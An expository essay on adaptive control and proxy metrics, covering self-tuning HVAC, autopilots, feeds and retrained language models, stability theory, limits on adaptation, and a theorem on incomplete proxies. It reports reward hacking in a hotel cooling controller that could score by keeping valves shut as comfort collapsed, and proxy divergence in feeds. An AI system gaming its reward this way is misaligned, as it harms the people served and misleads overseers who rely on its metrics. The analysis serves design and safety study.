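# Adaptive controllers and proxy metrics: how short-term targets erode long-term safety, and what limits on adaptation can prevent

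## Adaptive controllers, their metrics and two ways they fail

An adaptive controller is a system that acts on something and, while in use, adjusts its own settings based on the results it measures. The idea dates from the autopilots of the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces an early engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described a control system that monitors its own performance and changes its parameters to improve it. That description now also fits software that ranks a social media feed and retrains on each day's clicks. Some measured quantity has to stand for performance, and a quantity that a machine can read every few minutes is seldom what its owners care about. An adaptive controller can fail in two ways. Its adjustments can make the controlled system oscillate, or they can work smoothly and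 improve the measured quantity while worsening the outcome it was meant to represent.

*Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* reserves the term "adaptive" for a controller of fixed structure whose parameters change automatically as new information arrives. This excludes gain scheduling, in which the controller takes its settings from a table that engineers worked out in advance. An aircraft, for example, may carry a table with one setting for each speed and altitude.

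### A cooling system that retunes itself

An office building, for example, might cool its rooms with chilled water. A valve sets how much water flows through a coil, and a fan blows air across the coil. A thermostat opens the valve when the room is warmer than a target of, say, 24 °C. In engineering, the *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, here the building with its air, pipes and machinery. The thermostat and valve form the *inner loop*. Its settings are the target temperature, the running hours and the gain, which is how far the valve opens for each degree above the target.

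In many buildings a technician chooses these settings once and leaves them. The adaptive version adds a second loop around the first, an arrangement that Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, draw as a regular feedback loop and a parameter adjustment loop. Once an hour the outer loop reads the electricity meter and changes the settings by a rule, the *adaptation law*. A simple one is

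new setting = old setting − η × (change in hourly energy use per unit change in the setting).

The controller estimates the term in brackets by making a small trial change and comparing the readings. The factor η, called the *adaptation rate*, sets how fast the settings move for a given result. Other designs work indirectly, through a model. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026), a simulation study, the controller keeps re-estimating a small thermal model of each zone from sensor data, and a planner uses the models to choose commands.

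The second loop is useful because settings that suit a plant on a mild day may not suit it on a hot one. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) explain in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC), that a plant's response varies with its load. They also note that learning can tune the gains of an existing loop, choose the loop's targets, or replace the loop. The choice affects what can go wrong, because an adaptation law that can change the target temperature has a much easier way to cut energy use than one that can only change how briskly the valve responds.

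Hourly energy use is the *proxy metric*, the quantity that the controller is meant to improve and that stands in for a goal that is slower or harder to measure. An electricity meter doesn't show how well such a system serves its main purposes, which, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Heating, Ventilation and Air-Conditioning Systems*, are to help maintain good indoor air quality and to provide thermal comfort.

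### Four time scales

Air and water temperatures respond to the valve within minutes. Learning goes more slowly, and the plant's own drift is slower still. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put a learning controller in charge of chillers at two real sites, and their design shows all three speeds. They scored the controller on the energy used in each five-minute step and retrained it every day, on machines that lose capacity over months to years as scale, biofilm and dirt build up on the heat exchangers. (The drift can also jump. A cleaned heat exchanger recovers its efficiency at once.)

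A controller has to learn fast enough to keep up with the drift, but it should let the effects of one adjustment settle before making the next. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) based their analysis of slow adaptation on the second condition. If the adaptation gain is small enough, one can study the fast signals and the slowly changing settings separately. They also assumed that the plant is already stable, so on their account slow adaptation serves to follow or offset gradual changes, not to stabilize an unstable system.

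This scheme leaves out a fourth time scale, which is how long harm to the goal takes to become visible. Damp in a building can take weeks. EPA's *Moisture Control, Part of Indoor Air Quality Design Tools for Schools* recommends an indoor relative humidity below 60 per cent and warns that a couple of weeks of humid summer weather with the cooling off can leave a school with a mould clean-up costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A controller that adjusts itself every hour makes 336 adjustments in two weeks, and nothing in the electricity meter's readings would be a reason to stop any of them.

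The *horizon* of a metric is how far into the future it counts consequences. A horizon that suits one decision can be useless for another. Luo and colleagues did not let their controller decide the sequence in which the chillers switch on and off, because the plant had to balance the chillers' running time over several weeks, whereas a change in water flow took effect in about five minutes.

### The same structure in autopilots, feeds and language models

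Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that fixed gains can confine a high-performance aircraft to a small part of the conditions it could otherwise fly in. This limitation drove the early work on adaptive control. In a self-tuning autopilot, the aircraft is the plant. The inner loop moves the control surfaces, and the adaptation law changes that loop's gains to reduce the error between the aircraft's actual response and a reference response. An early version, the MIT rule of 1958, used the gradient of the squared error to adjust the gains. The metric almost matches the goal here, because the pilot wants the aircraft to follow the command and the error shows within seconds whether it does.

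In a feed-ranking system, the plant is a population of users. The inner loop scores and orders the available items each time someone opens the app, often based on what that person has just clicked. Regular retraining on logged behaviour serves as the adaptation law, with clicks or viewing time as the metric. This metric is much further from the goal than the autopilot's. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that a recommender may deal with the same user for months or years, while the learning systems behind it often optimise short-term measures of success.

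A language model and its developer's training process together form an adaptive controller if the developer keeps retraining the model on users' reactions. The inner loop is the conversation, in which the model answers each message with its parameters fixed. The adaptation law is the training, which makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. A model that nobody updates after release is not an adaptive controller. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model. Its developers warn that training only on raw interaction sequences could favour immediate clicks at the expense of exploring the catalogue and of long-term retention. They therefore weight the training by estimates of how strongly each kind of short-term event is associated with long-term outcomes, in effect replacing a crude proxy with a better one.

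An air-conditioned room obeys the same physics whatever the controller has learned, but a feed's users form habits, get bored, work out how the system treats them, and leave. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) lists novelty effects and such "user learning" among the reasons the same metric can behave differently in the short and long term. A feed can therefore raise its clicks by changing what people want, which an air conditioner can hardly do.

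Users also have their own interests. In the office building, the pipes are the plant and the tenants are the beneficiaries, but a feed's users are both. Feldbaum argued in 1960, in work that Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, that controlling an uncertain system requires some probing, meaning actions taken to gain information. A feed that probes its users is experimenting on people, who, unlike valves, can be wronged.

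### Why designers choose short horizons

For sound practical reasons, designers usually adapt a controller to a metric instead of the goal itself, even though adapting it to the goal might avoid the problems caused by the gap between the two.

Controllers need measurements to adapt. Luo and colleagues took readings every five minutes, which gave them about 300 samples a day. They still found this very limiting, because facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. A metric measured once a month would provide only twelve samples a year.

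Goal metrics are also noisy. Whether a subscriber stays with a streaming service depends on price, competitors and much else, and very little on any single change to the recommendations. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a study from Netflix, Chou (2026) observes that the vast majority of product changes affect retention so slightly that only very large experiments can detect it. ("North star" is the industry's term for the metric that directly measures success.) By the standard formula, the number of users needed in each group is proportional to ω/τ², where ω is the variance of the metric between users and τ is the effect to be detected. Chou's simulation, with values meant to be realistic, uses a variance of 16 and a typical effect of 0.1 for the north star, and a variance of 25 and a typical effect of 1 for the proxy. An 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent level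 then requires roughly 20,000 users per group for the north star and about 310 for the proxy.

Long-term outcomes are also hard to trace to particular decisions. A click follows within seconds of the item that prompted it, but when a member cancels in March, any of the thousands of recommendations since Christmas could be to blame. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study from Pinterest, gives this difficulty as one reason why optimising retention directly is hard, and uses signals from users' near-term activity instead. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a learner facing a delayed outcome must ignore all the irrelevant decisions in between, and that the number of possible paths often grows combinatorially with the delay. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes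 the same problem in language models that carry out long tasks, where a single score at the end, spread over every decision, does not show which choice mattered.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports an inverse relation between how sensitive a proxy is in the short term and how well it detects movements in the long-term goal metric. Chou likewise notes that precision tends to trade off with alignment to the north star metric. The metric from which a controller could learn fastest is therefore likely to be less closely tied to the goal. Noise also makes that tie harder to check. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) compares short-term and long-term results over 554 experiments and finds that the noise in the two is correlated, so part of any apparent agreement may be shared noise. These findings come from online experiments, and it is unclear how far they apply to buildings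 or aircraft.

### Loop instability and proxy divergence

In *loop instability*, adaptation makes the controlled system oscillate or diverge, so that even the metric gets worse. In *proxy divergence*, the metric keeps improving while the goal gets worse.

If the office building's adaptation rate is too high, its target temperature can swing back and forth. On a humid August day, the controller raises the target by two degrees. The chiller idles while the rooms warm up, energy use drops, and the adaptation law raises the target again. When the rooms reach the new target, the chiller starts up. The law registers a rise in energy use just after a rise in the target, so it lowers the target by a large step. The chiller then runs at full power to cool the whole building, energy use jumps, and the law reverses again. By evening the building has used more energy than it did under the old fixed settings,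 and the increase is visible on the meter. Such swings also do physical damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) lists wasted energy and excessive wear among the effects of oscillating valves, though the oscillation there is caused by friction in the valve, not by adaptation.

Now suppose that the adaptation rate is low and each step is small. The target rises slowly, the night-time running hours fall, and energy use drops a little each week without any oscillation. But the coil dries the air only while it is cold, so humidity in the storerooms climbs past 60 per cent, and in September somebody finds mould in a cupboard. The controller's log records a month of steady improvement. Lowering the adaptation rate further would only have delayed the mould, although it would have stopped the oscillation in the other building.

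People can produce the second outcome without an algorithm. *Shutdown Do's And Don'ts* (2003), a trade-press article in ACHR News, quotes a Louisiana health official on the many schools there that switched off their air conditioning over the summer to save money, and warns of the mould that can follow. A learning system can also produce this outcome on its own. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for a hotel's cooling valves. Its designers ruled out any reward for using less energy than a set threshold, because the controller could then earn reward by keeping a valve closed while comfort collapsed. The reward formula included a penalty for discomfort, but the penalty stops growing once a room is 2 °C off target, which helps to explain how an energy bonus could outweigh it. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for such behaviour, in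 which a learned policy scores well on its reward in ways its designers did not intend. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, logging its recommendations without carrying them out.

The autopilot's metric is close to its goal, so its main risk is loop instability. The feed and the language model are mainly at risk of proxy divergence, and the cooling system can fail in either way.

### Limits on adaptation

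*Bounded adaptation* means limiting how fast or how far a controller may change itself. A *rate limit* caps how much the controller's settings or behaviour may change per update or per unit of time. A *distance limit* caps the total change from a fixed, approved version. *Rollback* restores an earlier version of the controller. A *human checkpoint* requires a person's approval before a change takes effect or continues.

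Limiting how fast an actuator moves is different from limiting how fast a controller learns, and the hotel controller of Ali and colleagues does both. A clamp stops each valve from moving by more than 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. This smooths the commands but does not limit the learning. A policy that had learned to keep the valve shut could still take it from fully open to closed in ten cycles, or 50 minutes. Separate limits apply to the learning. Training runs only at night, for at most 10,000 updates, and a penalty pulls each new version towards the actions of the policy already in service. In the planned four-week test that policy is one frozen version, so the penalty acts as a soft limit on how far new versions can move from it. If the reference were instead replaced after every nightly update, the penalty would restrain only the change from one night to the next, and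 small changes could add up to a large one.

The hotel system can also be rolled back by copying back an old file, and it has an optional human checkpoint. An operator can promote a cooling unit from shadow mode to active control, but the software can also do so itself after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40 per cent. The clamp once interfered with the learning. An automatic rule for how much randomness the controller put into its actions kept adjusting towards a level that the clamp made unreachable, so Ali and colleagues replaced the rule with a fixed schedule.

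## Control theory: how fast a controller can safely adapt

Control engineers have studied loop instability since the first adaptive autopilots, and in simple cases they can calculate the adaptation rate at which it begins. At first, designers flew adaptive schemes without analysing them. Åström (2018), in the slides *Adaptive Control - A Perspective*, calls those years "the brave era" and lists the 1967 crash of an X-15 research aircraft among the disasters.

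### The MIT rule

Suppose that an aircraft responds to the stick in the right manner but with unknown strength. Its output y obeys

y″ + ay′ + by = kₚu,

where u is the controller's signal, each prime marks a rate of change, and the positive constants a and b set the damping and the stiffness. Engineers write this plant as kₚ/(s² + as + b), with s standing for differentiation. The designer wants the aircraft to respond like a reference model, which has the same a and b, a chosen strength kₘ, and the pilot's command r as its input. The controller therefore multiplies the command by an adjustable gain k, so that u = kr. The right gain is kₘ/kₚ, but nobody can set it in advance because kₚ is unknown.

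The MIT rule finds the gain by gradient descent on the squared error. Let e be the plant's output minus the model's output yₘ. Gradient descent on ½e² changes k at a rate proportional to −e·(∂e/∂k). A small increase in k changes the error by kₚ times the filtered command, which is the same as (kₚ/kₘ)yₘ. If a single adaptation rate g absorbs the positive constants, the rule is

k′ = −g·e·yₘ.

Now hold the command at a constant value R. The model's output settles at kₘR/b, and if g absorbs the factor 1/b as well, the rule becomes k′ = −g·kₘ·R·e. The error itself obeys e″ + ae′ + be = (kₚk − kₘ)R. Differentiating this equation once and substituting the rule for k′ gives

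e‴ + ae″ + be′ + g·kₘ·kₚ·R²·e = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on such equations, the error dies away only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. The loop is therefore unstable once g·kₘ·kₚ·R² exceeds ab.

If a = 2, b = 1 and kₘ = kₚ = g = 1, then with R = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The loop is stable, and the error shrinks to about a third of its size with each cycle. With R = 2 the left side rises to 4, which exceeds the right side, and the error roughly doubles with each cycle, although the controller, the aircraft and the adaptation rate have not changed. The command is squared in the condition because a stronger command makes a given mistake in the gain produce a larger error and also makes the rule react more strongly to each unit of error. An adaptation rate that passed every test with gentle commands can therefore fail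 the first time a pilot pulls hard. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, gives this unpredictable failure of the MIT rule as one reason practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control.

The usual design rule is to separate the time scales, so that the settings change much more slowly than the plant responds. In the example, cutting g tenfold, to 0.1, raises the largest stable command a little over threefold, from about 1.4 to about 4.5. But slower adaptation also takes longer to correct the gain. For small g, the gain approaches its correct value at the rate g·kₘ·kₚ·R²/b, so with g = 0.1 the time constant is 10 seconds when R = 1 and 40 seconds when R = 0.5. The controller can't keep up with a plant that changes faster than that.

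### When slower adaptation does not help

The calculation so far assumed that the model has the same form as the plant. Suppose the plant also contains a fast response that the designer left out of the model, such as the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Slow commands pass through this factor almost unchanged, but fast ones are delayed, and the delay reaches a quarter of a cycle at √229, or about 15.1 radians per second (2.4 cycles per second).

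If adaptation is slow, one can treat k as fixed over each cycle of the command and average the rule, the approach that Kokotovic and colleagues made precise. For a sinusoidal command of amplitude R, the averaged rule has the form

k′ = −g·R²·(A·cos φ·k − B),

where A and B are positive constants and φ is the phase difference between plant and model. While φ is below 90 degrees, k settles. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, the term in k changes sign, and k grows exponentially for every positive g.

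The plant's output is now falling while the model's output rises. Increasing the gain widens this mismatch, which causes the rule to increase the gain further. A lower adaptation rate only delays the failure. To prevent it, the designer has to improve the model or keep fast commands from reaching the adaptation law.

Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that once engineers recognised the danger of phase lag, they turned from gradient descent to a method named after the mathematician Lyapunov. The designer first writes down a quantity that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be, then picks an adaptation law under which that quantity can never rise. For a first-order plant with e′ = −αe + βθ̃φ, where α and β are positive constants, θ̃ is the error in the setting and φ now denotes a measured signal, a suitable quantity is

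V = ½e² + (β/2γ)θ̃².

Choosing θ̃′ = −γφe cancels the cross terms and leaves V′ = −αe², which is never positive, however large the adaptation rate γ. This rule looks almost the same as the MIT rule, but it comes with a proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had extended such proofs to broad classes of plants, though the proofs still applied only if the plant had the form the designer assumed.

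### Bursting

Some adaptive loops run smoothly for a long time, suddenly oscillate violently, and then settle without intervention. Engineers call this bursting, and they can explain it using a very simple plant.

Suppose the plant is y′ = u and the controller applies u = θ₁r + θ₂y, where r is the command, y is the output, and the settings θ₁ and θ₂ are adjustable. If the designer wants the response yₘ′ = −yₘ + r, the right settings are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. Suppose also that the command stays at a constant R for a long time and the output has settled at R. The output stays there as long as u = 0, which holds for every pair with θ₁ = −θ₂. The settings (1, −1) and (−3, 3) therefore produce the same constant output with zero error.

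They are very different controllers, because with θ₂ = 3 any small departure from R grows. But while the output is constant, no measurement distinguishes the good pair from the bad one, and slight noise or a small steady disturbance can push the settings along the line from the good pair towards the bad one. Once θ₂ passes zero, the loop becomes unstable and the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes y differ from r, so the data now determine θ₁ and θ₂ individually, and the adaptation law moves both back towards their correct values. The oscillation dies out, the output settles, and the drift can start again.

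The missing ingredient is *persistent excitation*. Collect the measured signals, here r and y, in a vector w. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number δ > 0 such that, over every window of that length and for every unit vector v,

∫ (w·v)² dt ≥ δ.

Persistent excitation requires the signals to keep varying in every direction in which the settings could be wrong. With y = r = R, the integral is zero for v = (1, −1)/√2, the direction of the drift, so the condition fails. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) state in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* that persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to converge to the true values.

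Good regulation tends to remove persistent excitation. A cooling system that holds an office at exactly 24 °C for a month produces little information about how the building would respond under other conditions. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, compare this conflict between regulation and learning to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where an informative action may reduce immediate performance. They also note that many adaptive controllers track their targets well without persistent excitation, because good tracking doesn't require a complete model of the plant. When disturbances are present, however, operating without persistent excitation risks bursting.

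Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, simulated the same plant with a friction-like disturbance of at most 0.5. For 85 time units the command was tiny, so the disturbance dominated the data, and the adaptation law moved the settings towards (1, 4), where they cancelled the friction. Then the disturbance vanished and the command jumped to 1. Without the friction, these settings were violently unstable, and the output burst before the adaptation law recovered. The bursts recurred as the cycle repeated.

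The size of the errors hardly depended on the size of the disturbance. A weaker disturbance can do the same damage with a smaller command and a longer drift. Tsakalis proved a version of this for the underlying estimation problem. For a wide class of algorithms, arbitrarily small disturbances can produce repeated errors whose size depends on the strength of the signals and on how far the estimates can drift. The proof concerns the worst case and does not show how often such a sequence of commands and disturbances will occur.

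### The dispute over Rohrs' counterexample

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues challenged the assumptions behind the new stability proofs. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which determines how far the output lags behind very fast inputs. The researchers argued that real plants always have unmodelled fast dynamics and some disturbance, even if only the 60 Hz hum of the mains.

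In the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues applied a controller designed for a first-order plant to 2/(s + 1) multiplied by the fast factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). They showed two ways to make the controller fail. The first was a command containing a sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input. The output and the gains grew together until the loop became unstable. A slightly larger sinusoid at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

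The second way worried them more. They held the command constant and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the measured output. The output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the loop failed. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a measured signal, and the disturbance appears in both. A sinusoid multiplied by itself has a positive average, which pushes the gain in the same direction for as long as the disturbance lasts. With constant commands, they found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried, and a constant disturbance caused it too. The time to failure varied inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure.

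The 1982 paper concluded that nobody could use any of these algorithms with confidence in a practical design. The 1985 paper limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, applied directly to physical systems, and discussed supplying enough excitation as a possible defence.

Åström (1985) made that defence in *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, a reply printed alongside the article by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted the simulations but explained that, under a constant command, the controller's settings have a line of resting points, and a disturbance makes them slide along it. A sinusoidal command shrinks the line to a single point, whose location and stability depend on the command's frequency. Åström's principle was "don't fit a model to bad data". If the designer cannot count on such a command, he argued, the controller should monitor the excitation and, when it is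 too low, either add a perturbation or switch adaptation off. Several practical systems already did this.

Excitation alone is not a reliable defence. As Rohrs and colleagues pointed out, the sinusoids that destabilized their loop were exciting by the usual definition. Strong excitation at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, does help, but even then the loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Åström in effect largely conceded the narrower claim, that the published algorithms were unsafe to install as they stood, by advising users to monitor adaptation and switch it off when necessary. The stronger claim of 1982 has held up less well. Anderson later described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and discussed it together with remedies. The opponents soon collaborated on a technical report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem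 for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

### Modified adaptation laws

Most of the remedies change the basic law θ′ = −γφe, where φ is the vector of measured signals. Gaudio and colleagues give the standard modifications and match each to a machine learning technique.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise:

θ′ = −γφe if |e| > d₀ + ε, and θ′ = 0 otherwise.

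Here d₀ is a bound on the disturbance's effect and ε is a small margin. The designer has to know d₀ and accept errors up to roughly that size. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone with a threshold of 0.6 shrank the bursts considerably, but the error during large commands rose, peaking near 2. The dead zone's counterpart in machine learning is early stopping, where training ends before the model fits the noise in its data.

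A dead zone also loses its worst-case guarantee if the plant slowly changes, which is the usual reason for adapting. During a quiet period, the plant's true parameters can change without producing any error, until the next change of command exposes the full gap between them and the controller's estimates. A recent design, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression (DADS), goes further for fixed but unknown parameters. Vernade and colleagues credit it with arbitrarily small regulation errors even when the parameters are very uncertain. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) extends the approach to some unmodelled dynamics, but only for a special class of systems.

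*Sigma-modification*, or leakage, adds a constant pull towards a reference value:

θ′ = −γ[φe + σ(θ − θ_ref)].

In the original form θ_ref is zero, which makes the method equivalent to ridge regression, a standard way of keeping a statistical model's coefficients small. If the signals carry no information, the settings return to θ_ref at the rate γσ instead of wandering. However, the pull towards θ_ref also biases the settings permanently. With a single setting, a constant signal φ and no disturbance, θ settles at (φ²θ* + σθ_ref)/(φ² + σ), where θ* is the right value. For φ = 1 and σ = 0.1, θ settles about 9 per cent of the way from the right value to the reference. A variant called e-modification multiplies the pull by the size of the error, so the pull fades as the error does. The choice of θ_ref matters a great deal, because zero may be a poor controller, whereas a version that engineers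 have tested is a sensible place to return to. Distance limits on learned policies use a similar pull.

*Parameter projection* sets a hard boundary. The designer chooses a set Θ of allowed settings, and each update that would leave the set ends at its nearest point instead:

θₙ₊₁ = Π_Θ(θₙ − γφₙeₙ).

This helps against unmodelled dynamics as well as disturbances. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smooth form of projection to prove robustness for linear plants whose internal states the controller can measure. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, by Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, for any command, in a class of plants that includes Rohrs' example. Performance can still be poor when the signals are bounded. The settings can still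 drift inside the set, and Tsakalis' worst-case burst grows with the set's size. In the simulation, the set allowed θ₂ to range from −4 to 4, which included strongly destabilising values.

Tsakalis therefore also tried shrinking the set as data came in, by ruling out settings that the measurements had contradicted. After the first cycles, this removed most of the bursting without reducing accuracy as the dead zone did. The method needed more computation and a reliable bound on the disturbance at every instant, and its guarantee covered only plants that do not change.

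*Normalisation* deals with the problem in the first example. It divides the update by the strength of the signals:

θ′ = −γφe/(1 + μφᵀφ).

In the MIT rule with kₘ = kₚ = 1 and μ = 1, normalisation changes the quantity that must stay below ab from gR² to gR²/(1 + R²), which is always less than g. With g = 1, a = 2 and b = 1, the limit ab is 2, so the loop is stable for every constant command. At R = 2, for example, normalisation reduces the quantity from 4 to 0.8. In exchange, the controller adapts more slowly under strong commands. Normalisation does not fix the phase problem, because dividing a wrong-signed correction by a positive number does not change its sign.

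The last remedy, which Åström proposed, is to *switch adaptation off* whenever a measure of excitation, such as the integral above, falls below a threshold. The controller then keeps its last good settings and stops drifting, but it also stops following changes in the plant. The operator has to decide how long that is acceptable, or inject test signals that disturb normal running. Rohrs and colleagues also wanted a "safety net", a known stable backup controller to switch to, which is a kind of rollback.

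### Safe controller changes

Many adaptive controllers fit a model to recent data, then compute the best controller for that model. The second step can go wrong even when the model fits the data well. Anderson explains that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may make the system unstable.

Suppose that a controller applies u = K(r − y) to Rohrs' plant, with K = 1. The plant settles smoothly at two thirds of the target, as the model 2/(s + 1) predicts, so an engineer with this data would have little reason to doubt the model. The plant becomes unstable once K passes about 17, yet the model predicts that raising K to 20 would bring the output to within 3 per cent of the target and make the response more than ten times as fast. The data from K = 1 contained almost none of the fast motion in which the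 neglected dynamics show up, and the controller with K = 20 would depend on that motion.

It is safer to move only part of the way towards the new design, collect fresh data, and fit the model again. At K = 8 the plant is still stable, but its response rings about twice a second. A first-order model under this controller cannot ring, so the ringing clearly shows the engineer that the model is wrong, well before the plant becomes unstable.

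Control theorists use the gap metric to work out how large a step a controller can safely take. The metric measures how differently two plants behave inside a feedback loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plants that behave very differently outside a loop can still have a small gap. Given a constant input, the output of the plant 1/s rises forever while that of 1/(s + 0.01) levels off, yet the gap between them is tiny because they are almost indistinguishable under ordinary feedback. Each working loop also has a stability margin on the same scale. If the gap between the model and the true plant is smaller than the margin that a controller achieves with the model, the controller will stabilise the true plant too. Similarly, a replacement controller is safe if its distance from the present controller is smaller than the present loop's margin.

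That last statement gives distance limits a precise form. The limit is measured from a controller known to work, and its size depends on the margin of the loop in use rather than being fixed in advance. It applies to only one step. The margin may shrink after each step, so it has to be estimated again from new data, and keeping every step small compared with the first margin offers no protection. Because the engineer can only estimate the margin, a cautious design limits each step to a fraction of the estimate.

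*Windsurfing* turns this into a procedure, named after the way beginners learn the sport by starting in light wind. The engineer starts with a cautious controller that responds only to slow changes, and fits a model to data gathered while it runs. The next controller aims for a slightly faster response. If the predicted and actual behaviour agree, the engineer aims for a faster response again; otherwise, the engineer must first find a better model. Eventually the loop either reaches the target response or has too little margin for another step, even with a good model. In the second case, the engineer concludes that the plant cannot safely meet the target. The MIT rule has no such outcome because it keeps adjusting as long as there is an error.

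### The assumptions behind the proofs

For each guarantee, the designer must already know the form of the plant, a bound on the disturbance, or a region that contains good settings. Newer work relaxes these conditions without removing them. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers a wide class of nonlinear plants and tolerates unmodelled dynamics only below a threshold. It adds that a larger neural network may model the plant more accurately yet lower that threshold, because a deeper or wider network can react more sharply to small changes in its inputs. How these two effects balance is still open. Digital controllers update in steps, which adds another restriction. The Lyapunov proof above allowed any adaptation rate because it treated adjustment as continuous, but Vernade and colleagues note that rigorous proofs for step-by-step updates typically require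 small adaptation gains, normalisation, projection or something similar.

All of this work also takes the performance index as given. In the tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, the designer supplies the reference model the plant should imitate, or the weights in the cost function the controller should minimise. The proofs show that the error measured against that choice stays bounded or goes to zero. They contain no term for a quantity the designer left out, such as the humidity in the office building.

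## Mathematical models: when a metric parts from its goal, and what limits on change guarantee

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what can happen when the metric leaves something out, and how a rate limit, a distance limit and rollback differ.

### A controller that raises its load

A controller sets the load u on a machine. The machine's daily output equals its load, and output is the metric. Load also wears the machine down, by u²/20 a day, and the owner's goal is output less wear:

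V = u − u²/20.

The controller starts at u = 4, where V is 3.2, and keeps raising u because more load always means more output. The owner gains at first, as V climbs to 5 at u = 10. V then falls, returning to 3.2 at u = 16 and reaching zero at u = 20. The metric improves throughout, so this is proxy divergence without instability.

Suppose the owner notices the fall in V eight days after the peak and stops the controller. If the load has been rising by 1 a day, u is then 18 and V is 1.8, well below the starting value. If it has been rising by 0.1 a day, u is 10.8 and V is about 4.97. The goal can be rewritten as V = 5 − (u − 10)²/20. A controller that raises the load by r a day overshoots the peak by 8r, which lowers V by (8r)²/20, so the loss is a hundred times smaller when the rate is ten times lower.

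A *rate limit*, |uₜ₊₁ − uₜ| ≤ r, therefore gives the owner more time to notice a problem. It does not change the end point. If nobody looks, the slow controller also reaches u = 20, but on day 160 instead of day 16. The limit helps only when detection depends on elapsed time rather than on how far V has fallen. If the owner notices nothing until V has dropped by 0.5 from its peak, the load has reached about 13.2 at either rate, and slow adaptation only delays the discovery from day 10 to day 92.

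A *distance limit*, |uₜ − u₀| ≤ d, fixes the end point. With d = 3, the controller stops at u = 7, where V is 4.55. This is safe even if nobody ever checks, though V falls short of its maximum of 5. With d = 6, the controller would stop at that maximum, and with any d above 12, it could leave the owner worse off than at the start. To choose d well, the owner needs at least a rough idea of the wear curve.

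*Rollback* restores the controller but doesn't undo wear on the machine. By day 14 the faster controller has caused about 96 units of wear, against 11 if the load had stayed at 4. Returning to u = 4 immediately cuts daily wear from 16.2 to 0.8, but the 96 units remain. The owner also has to choose which version to restore. The original yields 3.2 a day and the version from day 6 yields 5, but the owner can't tell which is better from a log that records only u.

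### Goals with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this rise and fall is typical of a wide class of problems. They describe the world by L attributes. People want more of each attribute, so utility U rises with each one. A constraint C ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, represents limited resources. The machine's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the machine keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

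If the process settles anywhere, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Suppose that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact for every u.) Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the compactness condition fails, optimising at least one incomplete proxy doesn't have this result. The theorem concerns the limit of endless optimisation, so it doesn't establish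 when utility will fall and doesn't apply to a machine that somebody stops.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A feed that starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being has a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two together and lowers the other two equally, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

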